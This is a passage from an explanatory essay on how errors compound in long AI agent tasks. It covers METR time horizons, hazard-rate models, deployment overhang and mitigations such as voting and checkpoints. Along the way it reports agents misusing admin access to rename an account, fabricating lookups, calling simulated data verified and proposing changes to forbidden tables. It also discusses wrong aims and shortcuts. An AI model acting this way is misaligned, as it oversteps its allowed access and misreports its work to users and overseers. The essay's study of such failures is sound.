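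Turns can also lengthen on the same tasks as users come to trust the agent and stop approving each step. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that newcomers changed the mix of sessions and that people went back from hobby projects to narrower work after the holidays. A decline for those reasons would not be evidence about what the models could do.

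Comparing a 45-minute turn directly with the horizon of nearly five hours that METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 is equally misleading, because the turn is measured in the agent's working time and the horizon in human working time. If an agent worked six times as fast as a person, a 45-minute turn would cover four and a half hours of human work, close to the model's limit. At that speed, the median turn would cover about four and a half minutes of human work, far below the limit.

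### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a *deployment overhang*, meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It offers two pieces of evidence. First, the longest turns grew smoothly. If users were always working at the limit of the models' abilities, turn length should jump whenever a better model came out. Second, between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

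This counts against the premise that people choose tasks near the limit of what a system can do. The smooth growth is weaker evidence than the staff data, because people may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, which would smooth out any jump. For the staff data, Anthropic used Claude to sort sessions into four levels of complexity, and the doubling was within the top level. Staff may have moved on to harder tasks within that level, but not by enough to cancel out the improvement.

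However, an overhang does not by itself show that tasks are failing to keep pace with capability. Suppose users always assign tasks that the best model of six months earlier could just manage. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, their tasks are about 32% as long as the current horizon. These tasks grow as fast as capability, even though the users never work at the limit, and with *b* = 2/3 the failure rate stays at about 32%. It would fall only if users dropped further behind, or if progress sped up while their delay stayed the same. With a doubling time of seven months, the same delay would give a failure rate of about 40%.

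Anthropic's study shows that an overhang existed at the start of 2026, but not whether it was growing, which would require data on the tasks themselves.

### Whether the tasks have become harder

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to supplying such data. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had a model estimate what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace, using real job postings as a guide. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Estimated value also rose within particular kinds of work, by about 43% for building new software and about 32% for fixing broken code, so people switching to different kinds of work does not explain the whole increase.

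If price is roughly proportional to hours of work, tasks became about 27% longer. Over the same six months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have become 3.2 times as long, so relative difficulty would have fallen by 60%. On the curve with *b* = 2/3, a user whose tasks failed half the time in October would have had 35% of them fail in April. If the tasks had not changed, the failure rate would have been 32%, so the move to more valuable work would have offset very little of the improvement.

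Price is a questionable measure of difficulty, though. Anthropic calls its estimates coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time. On a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's pay and a model's success rate. METR mentions this result in a note but doesn't explain it. A 27% rise in value could therefore correspond to a larger or smaller rise in difficulty.

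Success rates give a more direct test, because they should stay flat if harder tasks cancel out better models. In sessions that produced code, they rose over the seven months both for people in software jobs and for everyone else. Anthropic judged success by having a model check each transcript for evidence such as passing tests, so it could not tell whether anyone later used the work. Users may also have become better at directing the agent. Beginners' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. Even if users' greater skill explains the rise, failures would still have become rarer.

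The kind of work also changed. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for data analysis and writing grew from about 10% to 20%. These tasks may be unfamiliar to the agent without being long, so comparing tasks by length or price could miss some of the added difficulty.

OpenAI reports a similar pattern among its researchers, who are about as motivated as any users to push an agent to its limits. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that handle increasingly complex tasks and succeed at them more often. The company also announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers clearly give better agents harder work, but since success is also rising, the work is getting harder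 more slowly than the agents are getting better. Many of the researchers also run several agents at once, so some of the extra capability goes into doing more work instead of harder work.

### Typical users and heavy users

The evidence is fairly clear that typical users' delegated tasks have not kept pace with capability. The median turn barely changed, the value of the average session rose by about a quarter while the horizon roughly tripled, and success rates went up. All of this evidence comes from one company's coding product, whose user base was growing quickly. Newcomers probably held the averages down, so people who used the agent throughout may have moved on to harder tasks faster than the averages suggest. Software engineering also accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface for developers, so little can be inferred from the data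 about most other jobs.

The tasks that heavy users delegate come closer to keeping pace with capability, but they do not seem to keep pace fully either. If run time tracked difficulty, the growth in the longest turns would be consistent with difficulty rising in proportion to capability, but there are good reasons to think it doesn't. The best evidence on heavy users comes from Anthropic's staff and OpenAI's researchers, and success rose in both groups.

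Failures can remain common even if task length grows less than proportionally with the horizon. Suppose a heavy user's tasks become 3.2 times as long each year while the horizon becomes ten times as long. With *b* = 2/3, a failure rate of 50% falls to about 32% after one year and 18% after two. If Naam is right that the horizon on real work grows more slowly than METR's, the failure rate would fall even more slowly.

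The tasks most likely to fail are also the ones people supervise least. On Anthropic's developer interface, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. An action on a complex task was about two and a half times as likely to have no human involved, which gives an early mistake more opportunity to spread through the rest of the run. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also assign harder tasks.

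## How small errors build up over a long task

When nobody reviews an agent's steps, one early mistake can ruin a long task. Longer tasks have more steps at which this can happen, so even an agent that rarely makes mistakes can often fail.

### When one mistake ruins the task

Suppose a task has *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *q*, regardless of what happened before. Suppose also that any mistake spoils the result and that the agent never repairs one. The agent gets the first two steps right with probability *q* × *q*, the first three with probability *q*^3, and the whole task with probability *q*^*n*. Setting *q*^*n* equal to a chosen success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the agent completes at that rate:

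*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*q*).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state this result as their Proposition 1, under the same assumptions.

| Chance of getting a step right (*q*) | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

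Even a low error rate can cause frequent failures on long tasks. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right fails almost two-thirds of 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of 1,000-step tasks, an agent can make only about one mistake in every 100,000 steps.

The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. Raising *q* from 99% to 99.9% lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues point out that task length can keep doubling while the gains in accuracy shrink. Going from 64 steps to 128 requires accuracy to rise from 98.9% to 99.5%, but going from 512 to 1,024 only requires a rise from 99.86% to 99.93%. They conclude that tests of short tasks can give a false impression that progress is slowing. However, each doubling still requires halving the *per-step error rate*, ε = 1 − *q*, and that may not get any easier.

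When ε is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on ε*n*, the average number of mistakes the agent would make over the whole task. If an improved agent makes a tenth as many mistakes per step and its user assigns tasks ten times as long, ε*n* stays the same. In the table, the agent with 99% accuracy per step on a 100-step task and the one with 99.9% accuracy per step on a 1,000-step task both succeed 37% of the time.

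### Ord's half-life model

Steps are awkward to count, because one agent may write a program in a single action and another in fifty. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, avoided this problem in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* by measuring progress through a task in human working time. Ord assumed a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute of work, given that the run has not failed so far, is always the same. The success rate on a task of length *t* is then

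*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, and in general doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

This is the continuous version of *q*^*n*, and it gives the same answer however one divides the task. An hour of work can count as one 60-minute job or six 10-minute jobs, as long as the agent has to get all of it right.

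The half-life model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to complete it more reliably. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon.

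Ord drew this curve over METR's published results for six AI models. It fitted about as well as METR's curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. He called the evidence suggestive and left a formal statistical test to others.

### Why the measured 80% horizon is shorter

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the half-life model predicts. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a METR report in May 2026 put the best public models' 50% horizon at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours, one eighth as long. But the two figures appear to come from different models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because their error ranges match those models' separate results. Metavert also lists both horizons for individual models, using METR's corrected data.

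| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | 80% horizon from METR's curve | Ratio of METR's two horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 95 min | 49 min | 1/6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 114 min | 66 min | 1/5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 232 min | 70 min | 1/10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 124 min | 90 min | 1/4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 110 min | 54 min | 1/6 |

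The estimate for any one model is very uncertain. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80% horizon runs from 52 to 159 minutes, which includes the predicted value. Still, all five models fall below the prediction, and a constant hazard is hard to reconcile with a ratio as low as 1/10.

One possible explanation is that the hazard falls as a run goes on, perhaps because the riskiest decisions come early, when the agent works out what the user wants and how the existing system fits together. Ord abandoned the constant hazard for this reason in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard generalisation of the half-life model with an extra parameter for whether the hazard rises or falls. A value of 1 means a constant hazard, and lower values mean a falling one. The fitted value was below 1 for every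 AI model and mostly around 0.6, which implies that the 80% horizon is about 1/7 of the 50% horizon. For people, the value was about 0.37.

The hazard may instead stay constant within each task, with some tasks much harder than others of the same length. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. Across both kinds, the agent's 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is about 43 minutes, very close to the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. After five hours, nearly every run on a hard task has failed, so almost all the surviving runs are on easy tasks and rarely fail after that. This makes the hazard appear to fall over time even though it is constant on each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

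Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that when the slope *b* of METR's curve is below 1, as it is for most recent models, a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task could produce exactly the same curve. We therefore cannot tell from the curve alone which of the three occurs.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard stays constant as the task goes on. If each task has its own constant hazard, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a task as in one attempt at a task of the same kind that is twice as long. The task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in both attempts should therefore be half the ordinary 50% horizon. It should be less than half if the hazard falls as a task goes on, and more than half if it rises.

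When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. In METR's original set of tasks, comparing runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models tested. In the enlarged set, the same comparison pointed to a rising hazard for three of five models, but that evidence disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks on which METR had timed people. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. This length was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas constant hazards would make it four times shorter.

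These results depend on assumptions that Zhao could not check, including that long tasks vary in difficulty as much as short ones do. A rising hazard could also mean only that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Still, the results favour a mixture of easy and hard tasks over a falling hazard. So does Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeed or all fail, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

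METR's curve-fitting method also accounts for part of the gap. METR reads both horizons off one curve, and a few failures on very easy tasks flatten it, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 80% horizon therefore went from about 1/10 of the 50% horizon to about 1/4. Errors in the estimated lengths of tasks probably also widen the gap. METR's rough correction for them would cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%.

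Whatever its cause, the gap matters to people deciding what to delegate. On a task a tenth as long as the agent's 50% horizon, the half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard, predicts failure 7% of the time, while METR's curve with *b* = 2/3 predicts 18%. Failures on fairly easy tasks are therefore less surprising than the half-life model suggests. On a task four times as long as the horizon, the half-life model predicts success 6% of the time and METR's curve predicts 28%, so an agent given a very long task has a better chance than the half-life model implies.

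The 99% horizon is very uncertain. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Catching mistakes

Agents can often repair their mistakes. If a program crashes, an agent can read the error message and try again. Suppose the agent catches and corrects a fraction *r* of its mistakes before they do any damage. The effective error rate is then

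(1 − *r*)ε,

and the agent can complete tasks 1/(1 − *r*) times as long at the same success rate. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches nine in ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%. Its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, exactly as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes in the first place.

Each increase in *r*, the share of mistakes caught, helps more as *r* approaches 1. Catching half of all mistakes instead of none doubles the length of task an AI can complete, and so does going from 90% caught to 95%.

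Checking can also do harm if the agent "corrects" steps that were already right. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong, and checking fixes half of those errors but spoils one correct step in 200. Checking then removes half a percentage point of error and adds back almost as much, so the error rate barely changes.

Whether an agent catches its mistakes depends heavily on what it can check its work against. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence. It also finds that the software that runs a model's tools and handles retries often limits how long a task the model can complete. A better test suite could therefore raise *r* without changing the model.

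A single value of *r* also doesn't show which mistakes get through. Suppose 80% of an agent's mistakes are slips that make the program crash, and it catches 99% of those. The other 20% are misunderstandings of the task, and it catches only 10% of those. The agent catches about 81% of its mistakes, but about 96% of the ones that remain are misunderstandings. In the billing example, the agent would fix a misspelled table name within seconds. If it misread how two tables fit together, it would probably build the same mistake into its tests, and they would pass. The result can therefore look like the work of a careful agent that was solving the wrong problem, even when the agent had the right goal.

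People may be better than AI agents at correcting their earlier failures. In METR's 2025 data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure per minute were constant, they would succeed on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that better correction might explain this, though he warned that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

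### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An error often puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to go wrong again. So far we have ignored this effect by assuming that a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next. For example, a driving system trained on recordings of a good driver has thousands of hours of data from the middle of the lane and almost none from the verge, so it hasn't learned how to get back if it drifts there.

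Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), for a learner that copies an expert. In the situations the expert meets, the learner has probability ε of choosing differently from the expert. Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved that over *n* steps the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as ε*n*².

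The square appears because an early mistake can spoil every later step. In the worst case, the learner makes its first mistake on a given step with probability about ε, then gets every remaining step wrong. If the first mistake is on step 1, all *n* steps are wrong; if it is on step 2, *n* − 1 are wrong, and so on. Adding these counts and multiplying by ε gives an expected total of about ε*n*^2/2 wrong steps.

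Suppose ε, the learner's chance of making a mistake at each step, is one in 10,000. If each mistake affects only its own step, the learner gets 0.01 steps wrong on average over 100 steps and 0.1 over 1,000, so a task ten times as long has ten times as many wrong steps on average. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong too, the averages are about 0.5 and 48, nearly a hundredfold increase.

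This matters when a task can survive some mistakes or when somebody has to repair the damage, but it does not change *q*^*n*, in which a single mistake is already fatal. An agent that went wrong on one step might need one correction, but one that has built on its error for 500 steps may have to start again.

In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced a remedy called Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger. They let the learner act, ask the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, add the answers to the training data, and retrain the learner. After several rounds, the learner has practised in the situations that its own mistakes create. If ε now measures its error rate in those situations, the extra damage it does is at most about *u*ε*n*, where *u* is the most damage that one wrong action can do if the expert takes over afterwards. The damage then grows in proportion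 to the length of the task, as long as *u* stays small. If an agent deletes a database with no backup, *u* is large, because even an expert could not restore the data.

Today's agents learn partly by reinforcement, in which they attempt tasks and receive a reward for good results. They therefore get practice in situations that their own actions created, so there is no reason to assume that their total error grows with the square of task length. But reinforcement does not usually provide an expert's correction at every step. Chen and colleagues observe that a single reward at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers increasingly add feedback on individual steps. Sinha and colleagues did find in their experiments that error rates rose during long tasks, so treating steps as independent is at best an approximation.

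### What the arithmetic implies for blame

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will fail about 63% of 1,000-step tasks if it doesn't correct its errors. This can happen even if the agent has the right goal and is capable of every step. These are still competence failures, because the agent cannot do the whole task reliably. Sinha and colleagues warn against treating such failures as an inability to reason, since an agent can know what to do and still make mistakes while doing it.

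A failure on a long task is therefore much weaker evidence of a wrong aim than a failure on a short one. Suppose this agent pursues a wrong aim in 2% of its runs, whatever their length, and always fails when it does. On ten-step tasks, honest mistakes cause only about 1% of the other runs to fail, so about two-thirds of all failures come from a wrong aim. On 1,000-step tasks, honest mistakes cause 63% of the other runs to fail, so only about 3% of all failures come from a wrong aim.

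That comparison holds only if the risk of a wrong aim stays the same however long the task is, but the risk may grow because a long task gives an agent more chances to take a shortcut. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of an honest mistake and a 0.01% chance of starting to pursue something else on each step, both risks build up in the same way, and a wrong aim causes about 9% of failures on tasks of any length. The formula *q*^*n* treats honest mistakes and deliberate shortcuts alike, so a high failure rate on long tasks does not show which caused the failures. To use the formula in an agent's defence, someone would have to measure how often the agent makes honest mistakes on individual steps.

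## Where real agents depart from the simple error model

The formula *q*^*n* assumes that an agent is as likely to make an error on step 900 as on step 9, and that one error does not make another more likely. Several groups have tested these assumptions by giving agents increasingly long versions of the same task. Agents usually get less accurate as a run goes on, and many runs that go wrong never recover. However, engineers can remove some of this extra error, and the error they can remove is a weaker excuse for a failure.

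### Models that read their own errors

Sinha and colleagues measured how often models make mistakes when carrying out a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Since the model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needed (the dictionary), it could fail only in execution.

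Five of the seven models that Sinha and colleagues tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that many failures, which does not fit a nearly perfect first turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. This was not just old mistakes carrying over, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong.

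The researchers considered two explanations for why accuracy fell in later turns. A model's *context*, the text it reads when it answers, grows with every turn, and models often do worse with long contexts. Or the mistakes in that text might cause new ones. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the history with wrong totals at a chosen rate and measured accuracy on turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than on turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. One possible reason is that training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors may be another error.

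Larger models lasted many more turns. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) were almost perfect on turn 100. But greater size did not reduce self-conditioning and seemed to make it worse.

Explicit reasoning protected models from the effects of their earlier errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were about as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle even four words at once, while R1, the reasoning version, handled more than 100. GPT-5 handled the most, 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432.

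Self-conditioning begins only after a first mistake, so it does not change the chance of a flawless run. It makes recovery less likely, which matters on tasks where an agent could otherwise repair its errors. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic tests, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in a text-based household game. They warn that judging which steps in such runs are correct is partly subjective.

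### Stretching the task

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task and used a program to check the answers. In the kind most like real agent work, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each point to find the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two steps. At 16 steps, the best model succeeded 33% of the time.

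A constant error rate often does not explain how quickly the models failed. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of eight-step chains, so a constant error rate predicts about 76% on 16-step chains (0.87 squared), but the model succeeded on 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, when the prediction was 45%. The samples were small, however. Every score is close to a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs each. Two small models even did better on 16 steps than on eight. None of the nine models was a leading one by 2026, so their collapse within 16 steps is weak evidence of what the best agents can do now.

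Across all four kinds of task, the simple formula still described the results better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, the success rate stayed high up to some length and then collapsed. Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and takes this as evidence of a rising hazard. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy can fall even if the agent makes no new mistakes. In the string-editing task, for example, one wrong edit makes every later answer wrong. The comparison between eight-step and 16-step chains avoids this problem.

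*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers lengthened tasks by adding steps that agents could not skip, such as permission checks, or by combining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. In every setting, success held steady or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on websites and later for operating systems and databases.

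If the error rate is constant, an agent that completes each subtask 80% of the time loses 20 percentage points on the first subtask, 16 on the second and 13 on the third, so the curve is steepest at the start. A curve that stays flat and then drops sharply suggests that the risk of failing each subtask rises as the task gets longer. Part of the drop could come from the scale, though, because the graph counts subtasks and each new one can add more actions than the last.

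Wang, Bai and colleagues also had a model sort the failures by cause, after checking it against human judgements on 40 runs. Bad plans for parts of the task and forgotten constraints were among the main causes. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent never to touch a company's payments tables, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index on them, although the instruction is still in its context. The researchers call this forgetting, but it would look the same from the outside if the agent had given the instruction too little weight.

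### Runs that derail

An early mistake can determine the rest of a run. In one simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

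Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) open *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* with this run as an example. They then analysed 95 other failed runs, mostly of teams of agents answering research questions, to find the earliest mistake whose effects reached the final failure. In the runs where they could measure its position, the mistake came a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run.

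Early mistakes can occur under a constant hazard, because when a task nearly always fails, the first mistake usually comes early. But for the median first mistake to come 18% of the way through a run, agents with a constant hazard would have to fail about 98% of the time. More likely, early decisions were riskier, or runs continued long after the first mistake. An agent stuck in a loop adds steps to the end of its run, so the original mistake falls at a smaller fraction of the total.

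The agents' behavior after the mistake is harder to reconcile with independent errors. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but an agent acted on that evidence in only seven. One checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents retried, replanned or otherwise responded in 34 runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

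An AI model did this analysis, and no human has checked its work systematically. In 59% of the runs that already had a human label, the model placed the starting point within one step of that label. It also classed 26% of the original mistakes as fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that the agent never made, and these were probably not all honest mistakes.

Some failures had nothing to do with the agents' ability or aims. In 26 of 58 runs from one system, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

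In their survey *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues call independent errors a "useful null model", or baseline for comparison, but do not think the evidence supports treating independence as a law. Their best counterexample is Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that derail, often into loops from which it rarely recovers. If mistakes were small and independent, long runs by the same model would look much alike. At a 1% error rate, for example, most 1,000-step runs would contain between about four and 16 mistakes. Instead, runs tend to go either well or very badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. A full context does not seem to be the trigger, since derailment showed no clear link to when the context filled up.

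### How the hazard can both rise and fall

These experiments mostly suggest that the hazard rises during a run, whereas the curves fitted to METR's data seemed to show it falling. Both can be true, because METR's curves pool many different tasks. We have already seen that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. It can do the same to a rising hazard. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and the chance of failing goes up every hour on both kinds:

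| Hour | Chance of failing, hard tasks | Chance of failing, easy tasks | Chance of failing, all surviving runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 26% |
| 2 | 60% | 2% | 21% |
| 3 | 70% | 3% | 14% |

The last column falls because, by the third hour, more than four in five of the surviving runs are on easy tasks. An agent that has survived for two hours is less likely to fail in the next hour than one just starting, but only because it is probably working on an easy task.

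Experiments and benchmarks also measure length differently. Sinha and colleagues lengthened a single task, while METR compares separate tasks that take people different amounts of time. Zhao points out that treating METR's curve as a record of what happens during a run means assuming that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a longer one. The assumption can't be tested with METR's data, because each task appears at only one length. Zhao suggests running agents on successively longer portions of the same task, several times each. The experiments with artificial tasks come close to this, but their steps are all similar. A real project may be riskiest at the start, when the agent is working out what the user wants, and become risky again later as the agent's context fills with old errors.

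### "Cannot do it" and "slipped this time"

Variation between tasks also matters for explaining failures. On tasks near its time horizon, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance of success on every task, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of tasks.

The tasks the agent always failed are the best candidates for tasks it cannot do. On the mixed tasks, its successes show that it had the necessary knowledge and skill, so its failures there are better explained as occasional slips. If the agent succeeds half the time on mixed tasks, two-thirds of its failures come from tasks it never completes. A user who sees one failure and tries the same task again should therefore expect success only about one time in six, rather than the one in two suggested by the overall 50%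 success rate.

Accumulated small, random slips most naturally explain failures on the mixed tasks, which on these figures are only a third of the total. They could also explain some consistent failures, if the agent slips so often that six attempts were too few to produce a success. An agent with a 30% chance of success would fail all six attempts about 12% of the time. But a consistent failure could equally come from a missing skill, a fault in the task, or a wrong aim that the agent pursues every time.

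An agent that succeeds at a task on some runs and fails on others may still have a wrong aim. Leike's test for misalignment requires proof that the system could have done the task, and an earlier success supplies it. The user then has to work out whether, on the failed run, the agent made a mistake or was trying to do something else.

### A million steps without an error

Engineers can stop small slips from building up if they can catch each one before the next step depends on it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Single models usually succeed with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, and fail soon after that. The researchers' system, MAKER, solved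 the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move.

MAKER gives each move to a new agent. That agent sees only the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the position that results. Several agents answer the same question independently until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes. If each agent is right with probability *q*, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

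1 / (1 + ((1 − *q*)/*q*)^*k*).

With agents that are wrong once in 1,000 moves, taking a single vote per move would have almost no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes would succeed about 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of three, as Meyerson and colleagues did, about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step. But the work must be split finely. If each agent had to make many moves at once, its answer would rarely match another agent's exactly, and the computation needed to reach agreement would grow exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

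The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small one that does not reason at length before it answers. Its error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the researchers added disks, but in Sinha and colleagues' test, accuracy fell as the run went on. The most likely reason for the difference is that each MAKER agent starts with a fresh context and never sees earlier errors.

Voting also requires that agents don't all make the same mistake. MAKER discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these tend to come from an agent whose reasoning has gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than chance would predict. Even with it, the agents needed 18 rounds to settle one move, for no obvious reason.

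Sinha and colleagues got only a small benefit from voting. They tried it on a model that had to add two numbers per turn without reasoning, which models do badly. Voting makes a usually correct answer more reliable, but it cannot help when a wrong answer is the most common one.

### Checkpoints and fresh contexts

Most agent systems use simpler methods than MAKER's. One is to save the agent's state at *checkpoints* and return to an earlier one when something goes wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the mistake would have been enough to recover in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. Returning to a checkpoint also cannot undo actions that affect other systems, such as sending an email.

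Based on a reading of the records, an independent checker that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the mistake in an estimated 74% of runs, and fixing the terms of the task at the start could have done so in an estimated 67%. Nobody has rerun the agents with these safeguards in place.

Another method is to clear or shorten the context. Sinha and colleagues found that models kept going for longer when they could see only their most recent turns, but Mittal found that success fell faster with task length when the agent's history was shortened. The results probably differ because the tasks require different information for the next step. The latest total is enough to continue a running total, and the position of the disks is enough to continue the Towers of Hanoi. An agent that also relies on its earlier reasoning loses useful information when that reasoning is removed.

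Shortening the context can also cause failures that look like disobedience. Chen and colleagues describe research in which software that summarised an agent's history dropped the safety rules given at the start, because nothing in the later work had mentioned them. An agent that then breaks one of those rules may no longer have a record of the rule.

### Which tasks can be split

Meyerson and colleagues' method works when each step is small enough that the right answer is likely and no wrong answer is more likely. The agent doing one step must also be able to pass on everything the next agent needs. The steps can depend on each other, as in the Towers of Hanoi, where every move depends on the one before. Copying records, converting files and applying a fixed rule to thousands of forms should all qualify, as long as the rule is clear.

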